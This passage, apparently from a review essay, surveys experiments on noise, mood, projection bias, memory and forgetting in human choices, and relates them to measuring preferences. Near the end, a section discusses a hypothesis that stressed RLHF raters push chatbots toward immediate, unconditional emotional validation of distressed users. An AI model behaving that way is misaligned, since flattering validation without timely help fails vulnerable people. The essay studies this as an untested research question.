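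Poor weighing can be systematic or random. A person who consistently gave too much weight to certain cards would make the same mistake whenever she saw the same sequence. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) draws this distinction between using the wrong strategy and carrying out a strategy imprecisely. Drugowitsch and colleagues showed people some sequences more than once and found that about two-thirds of the loss from poor weighing came from imprecision.

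Learning from experience can be imprecise in the same way. Suppose Omar thinks a slot machine pays about 50 points, and it then pays 60. If he usually moves his estimate 30% of the way towards the latest payout, he should now expect 53. If he updates imprecisely, he may end up at 56, and his next update will start from there. This error stays in his estimate until later payouts correct it, so it can push several choices in the same direction. That makes it more like a transient state than like noise added at the moment of choice, which affects only that choice.

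*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) separated noise in learning from noise in choosing by fitting a learning model to 154 people's choices between two options with uncertain rewards. The model needed both kinds of noise to explain the choices, and a second sample of 142 people gave similar results. People whose choices were noisier switched options much more often (correlation 0.71). People who learned less precisely made worse choices too, but they switched slightly less often than others. A test that measures only inconsistency could therefore miss someone who has settled on the wrong option because she learned its value badly.

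Noise is harder to identify in preferences than in the card game and the learning task, where the experimenters set which answers were better. To address this, Polania (2019) treats a person's ratings and choices as separate noisy readings of a value that neither she nor the experimenter can observe directly. In that model, the brain uses its limited capacity for representing values as efficiently as it can. The same process accounts for variability, biases and confidence in preference-based choices.

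### Brain activity during inconsistent choices

Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, looked for this noise in the brain. In a scanner, 33 people each made 108 choices from ranges of lotteries, where each lottery had an equal chance of paying one of two prizes. Raising one prize meant lowering the other, and the rate of exchange changed between trials. A person is inconsistent if she picks one lottery when a second is available, and in another trial picks the second when the first is available. Nobody was perfectly consistent, and the median participant had 59 violations of consistency, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random.

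The team then fitted a utility function to each person's choices and scored each choice's inconsistency by how much the overall fit improved without it. On trials with more inconsistent choices, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal, anterior cingulate and posterior cingulate cortices. Activity there also rose with the value of the chosen lottery. It seems odd that regions involved in computing value are more active when a person chooses against her own values.

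Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's valuation of each lottery varies from moment to moment, with occasional large upward jumps. Suppose two lotteries are worth 4 and 2 on average. Mistakes usually happen when the momentary value of the worse lottery jumps well above 2, say to 6, so total activity is high during them.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. People's inconsistency didn't correlate significantly with how clumsy they were with the controls or how imprecise they were with numbers, but a moderate correlation could go undetected in a group this small. When the team measured inconsistency by counting contradictions, without assuming a particular utility function, they found no brain region whose activity tracked it. They attribute this to the count varying too little, since 73% of choices scored zero. They also acknowledge that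 shifts in attention or strategy could make the valuations vary, so the scans don't show that the inconsistency comes from noisy neurons in particular.

People are rarely inconsistent when one gamble is clearly better than another, even if the two are close in value. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, while the other offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. In two experiments with pairs like this, people were inconsistent 2.4% and 5.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for gambles of similar expected value. These low rates are hard to explain if noise simply alters the final value of each gamble, because people should then pick the worse gamble fairly often whenever the two values are close.

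One explanation is that the noise affects how a person weighs risk. If Omar is bolder on some occasions than others, he will sometimes prefer a risky gamble and sometimes a safe one, but he will always prefer the 15% chance of £30. Another explanation is that people notice when one gamble is plainly better and skip the calculation. Either way, a single value of β won't fit all of a person's choices.

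### Is it really random?

A choice can look random to an observer who is missing a fact. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a person who avoids her favourite restaurant because she has just seen her ex walk in. An observer who didn't know about the ex would record the choice as noise.

Wang and Wilson tested how much of the noise in people's choices works like this. In each game, participants saw four payouts from two slot machines and then chose for themselves. Unknown to them, each game was repeated several minutes later with the same first four payouts. Suppose a person picks the machine with the lower average in 20% of games. If she does so at random, she should choose differently in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the pairs of identical games. If the payouts lead her to do it, for example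 because she tends to follow the most recent one, she should make the same choice both times.

The 65 people in the main analysis fell between the two predictions. The payouts they saw accounted for about 14% of the variability that the model had treated as noise (95% interval 5% to 29%). When Wang and Wilson tested their method on simulated players, it underestimated the standard deviation of the part explained by the payouts by about a third. A rough correction for that would raise the payouts' share to about a quarter.

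The payouts in that game don't explain the rest of the variability, up to 86%, but Wang and Wilson note that it could depend on where people looked, whether they were fidgeting, or what they remembered of earlier games. The same limitation applies to the card game. Repeating the cards shows only that the cards don't determine the answer. Tracking a participant's gaze and alertness as well might make the answer more predictable. The upper bound that Drugowitsch and colleagues put on how well anyone could ultimately predict human choices may therefore be too low.

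Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about why neurons' spikes vary. Some think most of the variation comes from inputs the experimenter didn't measure, such as signals from other brain areas or changes in alertness. In support, many neurons respond very reliably when the same current is injected into them repeatedly. Others think the brain generates much of the variation itself. Injecting current bypasses the synapses, where signals often fail, so it makes neurons look more reliable than they are in a working brain.

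The simulation by Nolte and colleagues gives each side some support. Internal noise was enough to make the exact pattern of activity unpredictable within a fraction of a second. But the number of spikes each neuron fired over a full second varied much less than in a Poisson process, the standard model of random firing. If real neurons' spike counts vary about as much as in a Poisson process, these results imply that a small local circuit does not generate that variation by itself. The difference between spike timing and spike count matters for choices because a decision that depends on how many spikes arrive over half a second will be less sensitive to their exact timing.

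Noise also had less effect when the circuit received a strong signal. Nolte and colleagues fed it spikes that other researchers had recorded while moving a rat's whiskers. A small group of neurons then fired at almost exactly the same times in every run, even though the synapses were unreliable.

The simulation can't show that the brain's noise is truly random, because the team built the randomness in. Their version without randomness diverged just as completely after one extra spike, so a brain could be unpredictable even if nothing in it happened by chance. Someone trying to learn what Nadia wants needs to know which causes of her inconsistency they can measure. They could explain some of it by recording the time of day or how long she took to answer, but they couldn't record the state of every synapse.

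### Exploration and mental sampling

Some variability in choices helps people. Suppose Nadia has a favourite restaurant and notices a new one. If she is leaving town tomorrow, her best choice is the favourite. If she is staying for a month, trying the new one may pay off even if she expects it to be worse, because she can return to it if she likes it. Researchers call this exploration, and people can do it partly by choosing more randomly.

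In Wang and Wilson's experiment, participants' first free choice in a game was more variable when they had six free choices ahead of them than when they had only one. Noise that depended on the payouts rose by about the same ratio as noise that did not. This suggests a single cause, and Wang and Wilson propose that the payouts had less influence on people's choices when exploring was worthwhile. In the diffusion model, *k* would fall while *s* stayed the same. Their earlier analysis of response times fits this, since they attributed little of the change to the bounds.

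A system that learned Nadia's preferences from her restaurant visits might misread her exploration and conclude that she likes the new place better, or that she doesn't care much where she eats. Her choice on her last night in town would be a better guide to what she prefers.

People also adjust the noise in their choices separately from the noise in their learning. In one of Lee and colleagues' conditions, the average rewards changed over time, so people had to keep checking both options. Compared with the other conditions, they chose more variably but learned the rewards more precisely. A person's noise level in one task may therefore be a poor predictor of their noise level in another.

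Noise may sometimes be useful. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, found that moderate noise inside artificial neural networks helped them adapt to uncertain conditions. This does not show that human brains are noisy because noise helps them adapt.

Sanborn and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that noise is essential to how people think. Working out every possibility and its probability would take far too long, so they propose that the mind considers a small sample of possibilities and that randomness drives its search for new ones. To estimate how often it rains in England, someone might recall a few days and count the wet ones. If it rains on half of all days and she recalls five at random, her estimate will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 13 points if it rains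 on 90% of days. People's repeated estimates of probabilities do vary most near 50% and less towards the extremes, which ordinary bell-shaped noise does not explain.

The theory also accounts for patterns over time. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds. Their errors stayed correlated over long stretches, and large changes were more common than normally distributed noise would produce. Sanborn and colleagues reproduce both patterns with an algorithm that usually moves from one possibility to a similar one but occasionally jumps to a very different one.

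If people's answers to survey questions are correlated in this way, asking repeatedly in one sitting will help less than it seems. The formula for correlated neurons also applies to correlated answers. A correlation of 0.1 between the noise in any two of Nadia's twenty answers in the earlier example would raise the error from 2 points to nearly 4.

The evidence for mental sampling comes mostly from estimates of times, prices and probabilities. Sanborn and colleagues say they have not yet extended their framework to preferences, or tested it on the card game and similar tasks that first revealed noise in how people weigh evidence. Even if an algorithm reproduces the pattern of human errors, the brain may work differently. Noise is also harmful in many situations. Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a driver who needs to press the right pedal, and Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart (2022),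 in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, note that imprecise reasoning can make people change their behaviour when nothing around them has changed.

People may not be aware of this noise either. In six experiments reported in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers judged the average tilt of several patterns at once. Herce Castañón and colleagues argue that people allow for the noise in what they see but overlook the noise they add when combining that information. If the same is true of preferences, Nadia could feel sure of an answer that would have come out differently a minute later.

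## How do mood and other passing states change what people choose and say they want?

Passing states such as mood, hunger and stress last longer than the momentary noise in the brain. Of these states, psychologists have modeled mood most precisely. Many of their models treat mood as a running total of recent good and bad surprises that fades with time.

### How surprises add up to a mood

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness on a slider, scored from 0 to 100. No prize was larger than £3, but happiness typically changed by 17 points from one rating to the next.

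The team then looked for a formula that would predict the ratings from earlier events. The best one was

happiness(*t*) = *w*0 + Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ[*w*1*C*(*j*) + *w*2*E*(*j*) + *w*3*D*(*j*)],

where the sum runs over all trials *j* up to the current trial *t*. *C* is the certain amount, if the person took it. If she gambled instead, *E* is the gamble's average payout and *D* is the surprise, meaning what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights *w* set how much each of these matters. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly past events lose their influence. It averaged 0.61, so a £1 prize had only about 8% of its original effect five trials later.

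Surprises had a larger weight than average payouts. Suppose Omar's happiness rises by 3 points for each pound of a gamble's average payout. It also rises by 5 points for each pound he gets above that average, and falls by 5 for each pound below it. He takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing, which pays £1 on average. Winning adds 3 + 5 = 8 points, while getting nothing takes off 5 − 3 = 2, although he is no poorer. If he had been 90% likely to win the £2, the average payout would have been £1.80, and winning would have added only 3 × 1.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 6.4 points.

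People's total earnings mattered little. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end.

The formula explained 47% of the variation in each person's ratings on average, but this overstates how well it predicts, because the team fitted the weights to the same ratings. When they used those weights to predict ratings in three other experiments, the median was a little above 23%. The general pattern is still well supported. It also appeared in a phone game with 18,420 players, and FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results. However, *surprise* may be too broad a word. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) found that happiness depended on surprises that helped people learn which option was more likely to pay, and was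 unaffected by surprises that were irrelevant to learning.

### How mood changes what people value

Mood also affects how people value what happens next. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people learned about two sets of slot machines by playing them. Between the two sets, they won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. Both sets paid out at similar rates. When people later chose between machines from the two sets, those who had described themselves as emotionally unstable preferred the machines they had played after the wheel if they had won, and the machines they had played before it if they had lost.

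A passing mood can create a lasting preference. If a good mood makes a machine seem better than it is, the person may still prefer that machine after the mood has gone. Retesting her on another day would then not reveal the mistake.

Eldar and colleagues think that mood evolved because this bias is often useful. Suppose an animal finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row. Spring may have come, in which case the other trees will have more fruit too. An animal that updated its expectations one tree at a time would learn this slowly. A good mood makes each new fruit seem better, so the animal's expectations rise faster. The same mechanism makes expectations too high when the good news has nothing to do with the next choice.

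In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) asked people general-knowledge questions and created good and bad runs by varying the difficulty and sometimes telling people that a wrong answer was right. After each question, people accepted or declined an unrelated challenge to squeeze a handgrip with about a quarter of their full strength. They could win or lose between €1 and €5 if they accepted, but only 50 cents if they declined.

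In the team's best model, mood (*M*) affects how good the feedback seems (*F*), which then affects mood. Leaving out some details, such as a gradual decline in mood over the session, the update rule is

*F*(*t*) = feedback(*t*) + δ*M*(*t* − 1)

*M*(*t*) = γ*M*(*t* − 1) + ω*F*(*t*).

Substituting the first line into the second gives

*M*(*t*) = (γ + ωδ)*M*(*t* − 1) + ω × feedback(*t*).

Mood therefore lasts longer than γ alone would suggest. The average γ was 0.77, so if ω is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, a person keeps 87% of her mood from one trial to the next instead of 77%. If γ + ωδ reached 1, her mood would never fade. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a strong loop of this kind might contribute to bipolar disorder. Episodes of mood disorder can last weeks or months, and they may look like a change of values in a person's answers.

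In Vinckier and colleagues' study, right-or-wrong feedback predicted mood better than surprise did, possibly because the team had only a rough measure of how well people expected to do.

To see how mood affected choices, the team modelled the value of accepting a challenge as

*p* × *k*g × gain − (1 − *p*) × *k*l × loss.

Here *p* is the chance of success, and *k*g and *k*l are the weights a person gives to gains and losses. Better moods went with a higher *k*g and a lower *k*l. Suppose Omar has an even chance of winning or losing €3 and both his weights are 1. The gamble's value is zero, so under a logistic choice rule with β = 1 he accepts half the time. If a good mood raises *k*g to 1.1 and lowers *k*l to 0.9, the value rises to 0.3 and he accepts 57% of the time. If he instead has a 90% chance of winning €5 and a 10% chance of losing €1, the same change in weights raises his acceptance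 rate only from 98.8% to 99.2%.

The results fit this pattern. Across all trials, people accepted about 4 percentage points more often in the best moods than in the worst. The difference was about 15 points for close decisions, where the model without mood predicted a chance of acceptance between one in six and five in six. Mood mattered about as much as the stakes or the difficulty in these decisions.

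These figures come from 23 people in a scanner, whose mood the team estimated from brain activity so that asking about it wouldn't influence their choices. In a separate group of 23, the moods people reported also predicted their choices, though the evidence was weaker. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* reports a similar effect in 30 people with electrodes implanted in their brains. Close choices, which are already noisy, are therefore also the ones that mood is most likely to change.

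### Lottery sales after a surprise win

Outside the laboratory, the effects look much smaller. Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), in *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, compared daily lottery sales in New York City with the results of local sports teams. They estimated how likely each team was to win by moving a running average 10% of the way towards each new result. A win is then a surprise of +0.7 for a team with an average of 0.3, but only +0.3 for a team with an average of 0.7. They calculated surprises in sunshine similarly.

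The researchers explored data from 2011, then tested their main hypothesis on data from 2012. New Yorkers bought more lottery tickets the day after local teams did unexpectedly well and on days that were sunnier than the recent past. They bought fewer after bad surprises. Results from other cities' teams had no comparable effect, and neither the number of local wins nor the amount of sunshine reliably predicted sales by itself.

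Large surprises moved sales by up to 0.5%. Otto and colleagues also say that people spend about $160,000 more when several teams unexpectedly win, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.5% figure. People in the city spent about $1.3 billion a year on these games, or $3.6 million a day, and 0.5% of a day's spending is only $18,000.

The study didn't measure mood, and the first sunny day after a cloudy week may bring more people past the shops. Extra foot traffic wouldn't easily explain the sports results, but dopamine might affect risk-taking without any change in mood. Otto and Eichstaedt (2018) used Twitter posts to measure mood in several US cities. Local surprises predicted a city's mood, which in turn predicted lottery spending. This supports the mood explanation, though the evidence is correlational.

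### Choosing for a future state

People often have to say what they will want later, when their state will be different. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people expect their tastes to change but underestimate by how much. They model this as

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state.

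If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly. If it is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose Nadia has just had lunch and is ordering a snack for an afternoon next week, when she will be hungry. A chocolate bar is worth 8 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while an apple is always worth 6. With an α of 0.4, she predicts that the chocolate will be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, so she orders the apple, but when it arrives she would rather have the chocolate.

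Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran this experiment with office workers in Amsterdam, who chose a snack to receive a week later. The researchers varied whether people were likely to be hungry when they chose and when they received it. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Hungry on delivery | Full on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
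| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both rows fall from left to right, so people allowed for their future hunger. But their present hunger also mattered, although it would be long gone when the snack arrived. We can roughly estimate α by treating these shares as utilities. The share for full people choosing for a hungry moment was 22 points below the 78% for people who were hungry both times. The full range, from 78% to 26%, is 52 points, so α is about 22/52, or 0.42. The share for hungry people choosing for a full moment was 16 points above the 26%, which gives 16/52, or 0.31.

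Some people may order healthy snacks in advance to restrain themselves, rather than because they mispredict what they will want. That could explain why people choose differently for next week than for today, but it less easily explains why their choice for next week depends on whether they have just eaten.

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found a similar effect in real purchases. When the temperature on the day of an order was 30°F lower, buyers of cold-weather items were about 4% more likely to return them. The buyers seem to have overestimated how much they would want the items on warmer days. A cold day could also have led them to expect a hard winter, but that expectation should have made them more willing to keep the items.

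A system that always asks Nadia about next week's meals after lunch will get consistent answers, all biased in the same way. It would do better to ask at the time of day when she will eat.

### Weather and parole

Some of the best-known evidence that passing states affect judgment has not held up well. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as evidence about their whole lives, unless they notice that it has an irrelevant cause.

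The original study involved fewer than a hundred telephone interviews. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, used survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) found some effect when they compared answers from the same Australians on different days, so the weather may have some influence, but the original result is not a reliable estimate of its size.

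This is consistent with the gambling experiments, which asked people how happy they were at that moment. Someone judging her whole life can draw on things she has known for years, such as her health and her marriage, which don't change with the weather. Declared values may likewise be less affected by mood when people have already thought about them. An annotator who has to form an opinion on the spot has less earlier thinking to draw on.

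*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined more than a thousand parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases heard at the start of a session and almost none of those at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judges took a food break. The explanation for this pattern is in doubt, though many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

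However, the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for this. Glöckner (2016) offered a further explanation in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will mostly rule unfavourably at the end of the session. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the decline even if hunger had no effect. Since nobody measured how hungry or tired the judges were, we can't tell from the rulings how much either mattered.

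### Sixty answers that are worth five

As Nadia's twenty answers showed, a longer sitting averages out noise but not mood. Even a modest effect of mood can therefore matter more than a larger amount of random noise. Let σs² be the variance that a person's state adds to her answers, and σe² the variance of the noise in each answer. If she answers *n* questions in one sitting, the variance of her average is

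σs² + σe²/*n*.

If she gives *n* answers in each of *m* sittings, and her state in one sitting is unrelated to her state in the others, the variance is

(σs² + σe²/*n*)/*m*.

Suppose σs² is 0.25 and σe² is 1, so that the noise has four times the variance of the state. The table shows what sixty answers are worth:

| How she gives sixty answers | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent answers |
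|---|---|---|
| 60 in one sitting | 0.267 | 4.7 |
| 30 in each of 2 sittings | 0.142 | 8.8 |
| 10 in each of 6 sittings | 0.058 | 21.4 |
| 1 in each of 60 sittings | 0.021 | 60 |

Five answers on five separate days would give a variance of 0.25, slightly lower than sixty answers in one sitting would give. But the sittings have to be far enough apart to limit the correlation between her states. If her states in any two of the six sittings were correlated at 0.3, the variance would be about 0.121, roughly double the figure in the table. If every sitting took place just after lunch, adding more sittings would not remove the effect of being full.

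The calculation assumes that a state shifts every answer by the same amount, but Vinckier and colleagues' results suggest that mood matters more for some choices than for others. Researchers could allow for this by including mood as a hidden variable in their models, or by asking people how they feel and recording when they last ate.

### When many raters share a state

AI developers usually collect ratings from many people, so one person's bad day should make little difference. But if many raters are in a similar state, adding more of them will not remove its effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may put many raters in a similar state. Some may moderate violent or abusive material before they rate chatbots, and others may have to rate conversations about suicide or abuse.

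Suppose raters normally choose response A over response B half the time, but stressed raters choose A 65% of the time. If 20% of judgments come from stressed raters, A will win 0.2 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points more often than it would if no raters were stressed. Adding more raters won't reduce this bias if the share of judgments from stressed raters stays at 20%.

Shared conditions also make the data less precise, because averaging removes less noise when raters' judgments are correlated, just as it does with correlated neurons. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their judgments are worth those of about 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots, so these numbers are only illustrative.

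Training can then enlarge a small shift. A reward model that fits a 53% preference for A over B exactly will score A about 0.12 higher. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to produce either response, the trained model will produce A about 77% of the time when it produces one of the two. Real training won't follow this formula exactly, but a shift of 3 points could still matter. Checking the reward model against more ratings from the same workforce might not reveal the problem, because those ratings would contain the same shift.

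Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that stressed raters will favour responses that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally but are slow to suggest help. If so, chatbots trained on their ratings should respond this way mainly to people in distress, and much less to people asking factual questions. Companies might also produce this pattern deliberately by designing chatbots to be emotionally engaging.

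This hypothesis has not yet been tested. The evidence that such work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available model, saved at successive stages of training, and collect five responses to each prompt. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' stress caused any difference. Showing that would require companies' records of what each rater had seen and when, or an experiment in which people compare responses under both calm and stressful conditions.

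## What does forgetting do to choices and to declared values?

People also give different answers because they remember different things on different occasions. Someone deciding whether to change jobs can't think of every consideration at once, and what occurs to her on Monday may not occur to her on Friday. Over longer periods, people forget what they used to think, so they can change their minds without noticing.

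### Choosing from a few memories

Suppose Nadia has six reasons to accept a job and four to refuse it, all equally important. If she considered all ten, she would accept. Instead, she recalls three at random and goes with the majority. There are 120 ways to draw three reasons from ten. In 20 of them all three favour the job, and in 60 two of the three do, so she accepts in 80 cases out of 120. In the other third, she refuses. If someone asks her twice and she recalls three reasons afresh each time, her two answers will differ about 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), even though her reasons haven't changed.

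Recalling more reasons reduces her errors only slowly. She still gets the wrong answer 26% of the time with five reasons and 17% with seven. How lopsided the reasons are matters more. If eight favour the job and two oppose it, she gets the wrong answer only 7% of the time when she recalls three. The kidney studies found the same pattern, with people switching on hard pairs and almost never on easy ones.

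When a person judges a picture, the evidence in the diffusion model comes from her eyes. In 2016 Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy proposed that when she chooses between two snacks, the evidence comes from memories that she retrieves one after another. Some of the randomness in her choice would then come from which memories she happens to retrieve, in addition to any noise in her neurons.

If they are right, people should need the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, even to choose between familiar snacks. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) found in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* that hippocampal activity was higher when people took longer to choose. Patients with damage to the region chose more slowly and less consistently than healthy people. Both results were weaker when people judged something they could see. *To What Extent Memory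 Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes similar patients who had trouble choosing between familiar foods but could compare numbers normally. These findings don't show which memories people used, if any.

Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, came closer to testing that. They first reanalysed the choices of 20 people who had played four slot machines with changing payouts. In one model, people keep a running average of each machine's payouts, with recent ones counting more. In the other, they recall a single past payout from each machine, usually a recent one, and compare those. The models can predict very different behaviour. Suppose one machine always pays 50 and another pays 100 on 40% of plays and nothing otherwise. The running averages are about 50 and 40, so a person who follows them will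 mostly choose the first machine. A person who recalls one payout from each will choose the second 40% of the time. The recall model fit all 20 people better, and including more recalled payouts did not improve the fit.

In their second experiment, 21 people chose between two machines that won or lost them $5. Each play came with a picture of a different everyday object. Now and then, the researchers showed a picture and asked whether the person recognised it. The picture came from a play 39 turns earlier on average, long enough ago to have almost no effect on a running average of payouts. Yet people's next choices leaned towards the machine they had played on that turn if it had won, and away from it if it had lost. The reminder had about as much influence as a real payout two or three turns earlier. The pictures encouraged people to remember individual plays, so people may have relied on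 such memories more than usual, but the first experiment gave no such encouragement.

Reminders have a large effect in Nadia's example too. Her chance of accepting the job is 67% without a reminder. If something reminds her of one reason against the job and she recalls two others at random, it falls to 42%. If the reminder is of a reason in favour, it rises to 83%. The wording of a survey question can easily remind her of a reason and bias her answer.

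The order in which people think of reasons also matters, according to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007. People who have just been given a mug typically demand at least twice as much to sell it as other people require to choose money over the mug. As an alternative to loss aversion, the usual explanation, Johnson and colleagues argued that owners first ask themselves why they should keep the mug, while the others first ask why they should take the money. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, so the first question has more influence. The reasons people listed differed in this way and predicted their prices. When the team reversed the order of the questions, the price gap disappeared.

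People can also forget an option itself. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* describes an experiment that Sebastian Gluth and colleagues published in 2015. Participants learned which snack belonged to each of several screen locations, then chose between pairs of locations without seeing the snacks. When they remembered only one of the two snacks, they tended to choose it, even if they liked it less than average and would probably have preferred the forgotten one.

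A follow-up, *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*, links the bias to what people believe about their own memories, so it may not be a simple failure of memory. Someone who can't recall a ski resort she once visited may take that as a sign that it wasn't very good. If good resorts are easier to remember, her inference is reasonable. But if a system asked her to name her favourite resorts from memory, her answers would depend on both what she likes and what she remembers, and repeating the question wouldn't separate the two.

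### When a learned value fades

So far, Nadia's reasons have stayed the same and only her access to them has varied. Her memory of how much she likes something can also fade. In the simplest model of this, a learned value moves a fixed fraction φ of the way towards some default in each period that she doesn't use it. After *n* periods,

value = default + (1 − φ)ⁿ × (learned value − default).

Suppose Nadia learns that one restaurant is worth 80 to her and another is worth 30. She expects a restaurant she knows nothing about to be worth 50, so the default is 50, and φ is 10% a week. After ten weeks away, (1 − φ)ⁿ is 0.35, so her value for the good restaurant has fallen to about 60 and her value for the bad one has risen to about 43.

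More noise would make her ratings of both restaurants more variable but leave their averages at 80 and 30. Forgetting moves the averages, in a direction we can predict if we know the default. Asking her twenty times after ten weeks would give a precise estimate of 60, which is not what she thought of the restaurant when she ate there.

Choices between these two restaurants would not distinguish forgetting from extra noise. The gap between their values has shrunk from 50 points to about 17, which in a logistic choice rule has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by 0.35. With β = 0.05, her chance of picking the better one falls from 92% to 71% either way. If she also visits a third restaurant every week and values it at 65, she would at first pick the good restaurant over the third 68% of the time. After ten weeks away from the good restaurant, she would do so only 44% of the time, because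 her value for it has fallen to 60. Extra noise could bring the 68% closer to 50% but never below it.

A reversal like this looks like a change of taste, even when forgetting caused it. One more meal might distinguish the two, since a value that had only faded would return towards 80. It is harder to identify the default that values fade towards, which researchers rarely know. For a restaurant, it may be the value of an average restaurant, but for a political opinion it could be the middle of the scale or whatever the person's friends think.

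### Does choosing change what people like?

Recalling a value may also change it. In *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* (Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues, 2020), people learned to associate images with rewards, then chose repeatedly between the images without receiving any reward. Afterwards, they preferred the images they had chosen, and avoided those they had passed over, compared with other images of equal value. Brain scans suggested that the choices had changed the stored associations.

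Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing changes preferences. In the classic experiment, a person rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, then rates them all again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so good.

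Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Omar's lasting values for two posters are 65 and 55, but noise in his ratings leads him to rate both at 60. He then has an 80% chance of choosing the poster he values more. His second ratings will average 65 and 55 whatever he chose, so the chosen poster will come out ahead by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. A researcher might conclude that choosing created this gap, when the choice only reflected a preference that the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rate everything twice before they chose. The ratings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the spread.

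Defenders of the effect replied with better controls. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* compares several experiments by one research group. The spread was 0.38 when people chose after the first rating and before the second, and 0.11 when they chose after both, so the artefact appears to explain less than a third of the spread. The same group had people choose "blind" between items they couldn't see. A blind choice can't reveal a preference, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply. Ratings still moved in favour of the chosen item, but only by 0.07. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, limited to designs that avoid the artefact, also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

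The blind choices suggest that choosing alone has a small effect. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* argues that most of the real change happens earlier, while people are deciding. When two posters seem equally good to Omar, he looks harder and works out more precisely what each is worth to him. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different experiments. But if the argument is right, his second ratings are better measurements than his first, and a system should give them more weight rather than treat them as contaminated.

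### Misremembering old opinions

A person who changes her mind often believes that she has always thought as she does now. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that demonstrates this. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, the researchers put them in groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against the group's view. Afterwards, students who had opposed busing were much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it had turned against it.

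The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, reminding them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students who had not been through a discussion recalled theirs accurately. On average, those who had supported busing before the discussion recalled having opposed it. They remembered being more opposed than the original opponents did. Nobody said the discussion had changed their mind.

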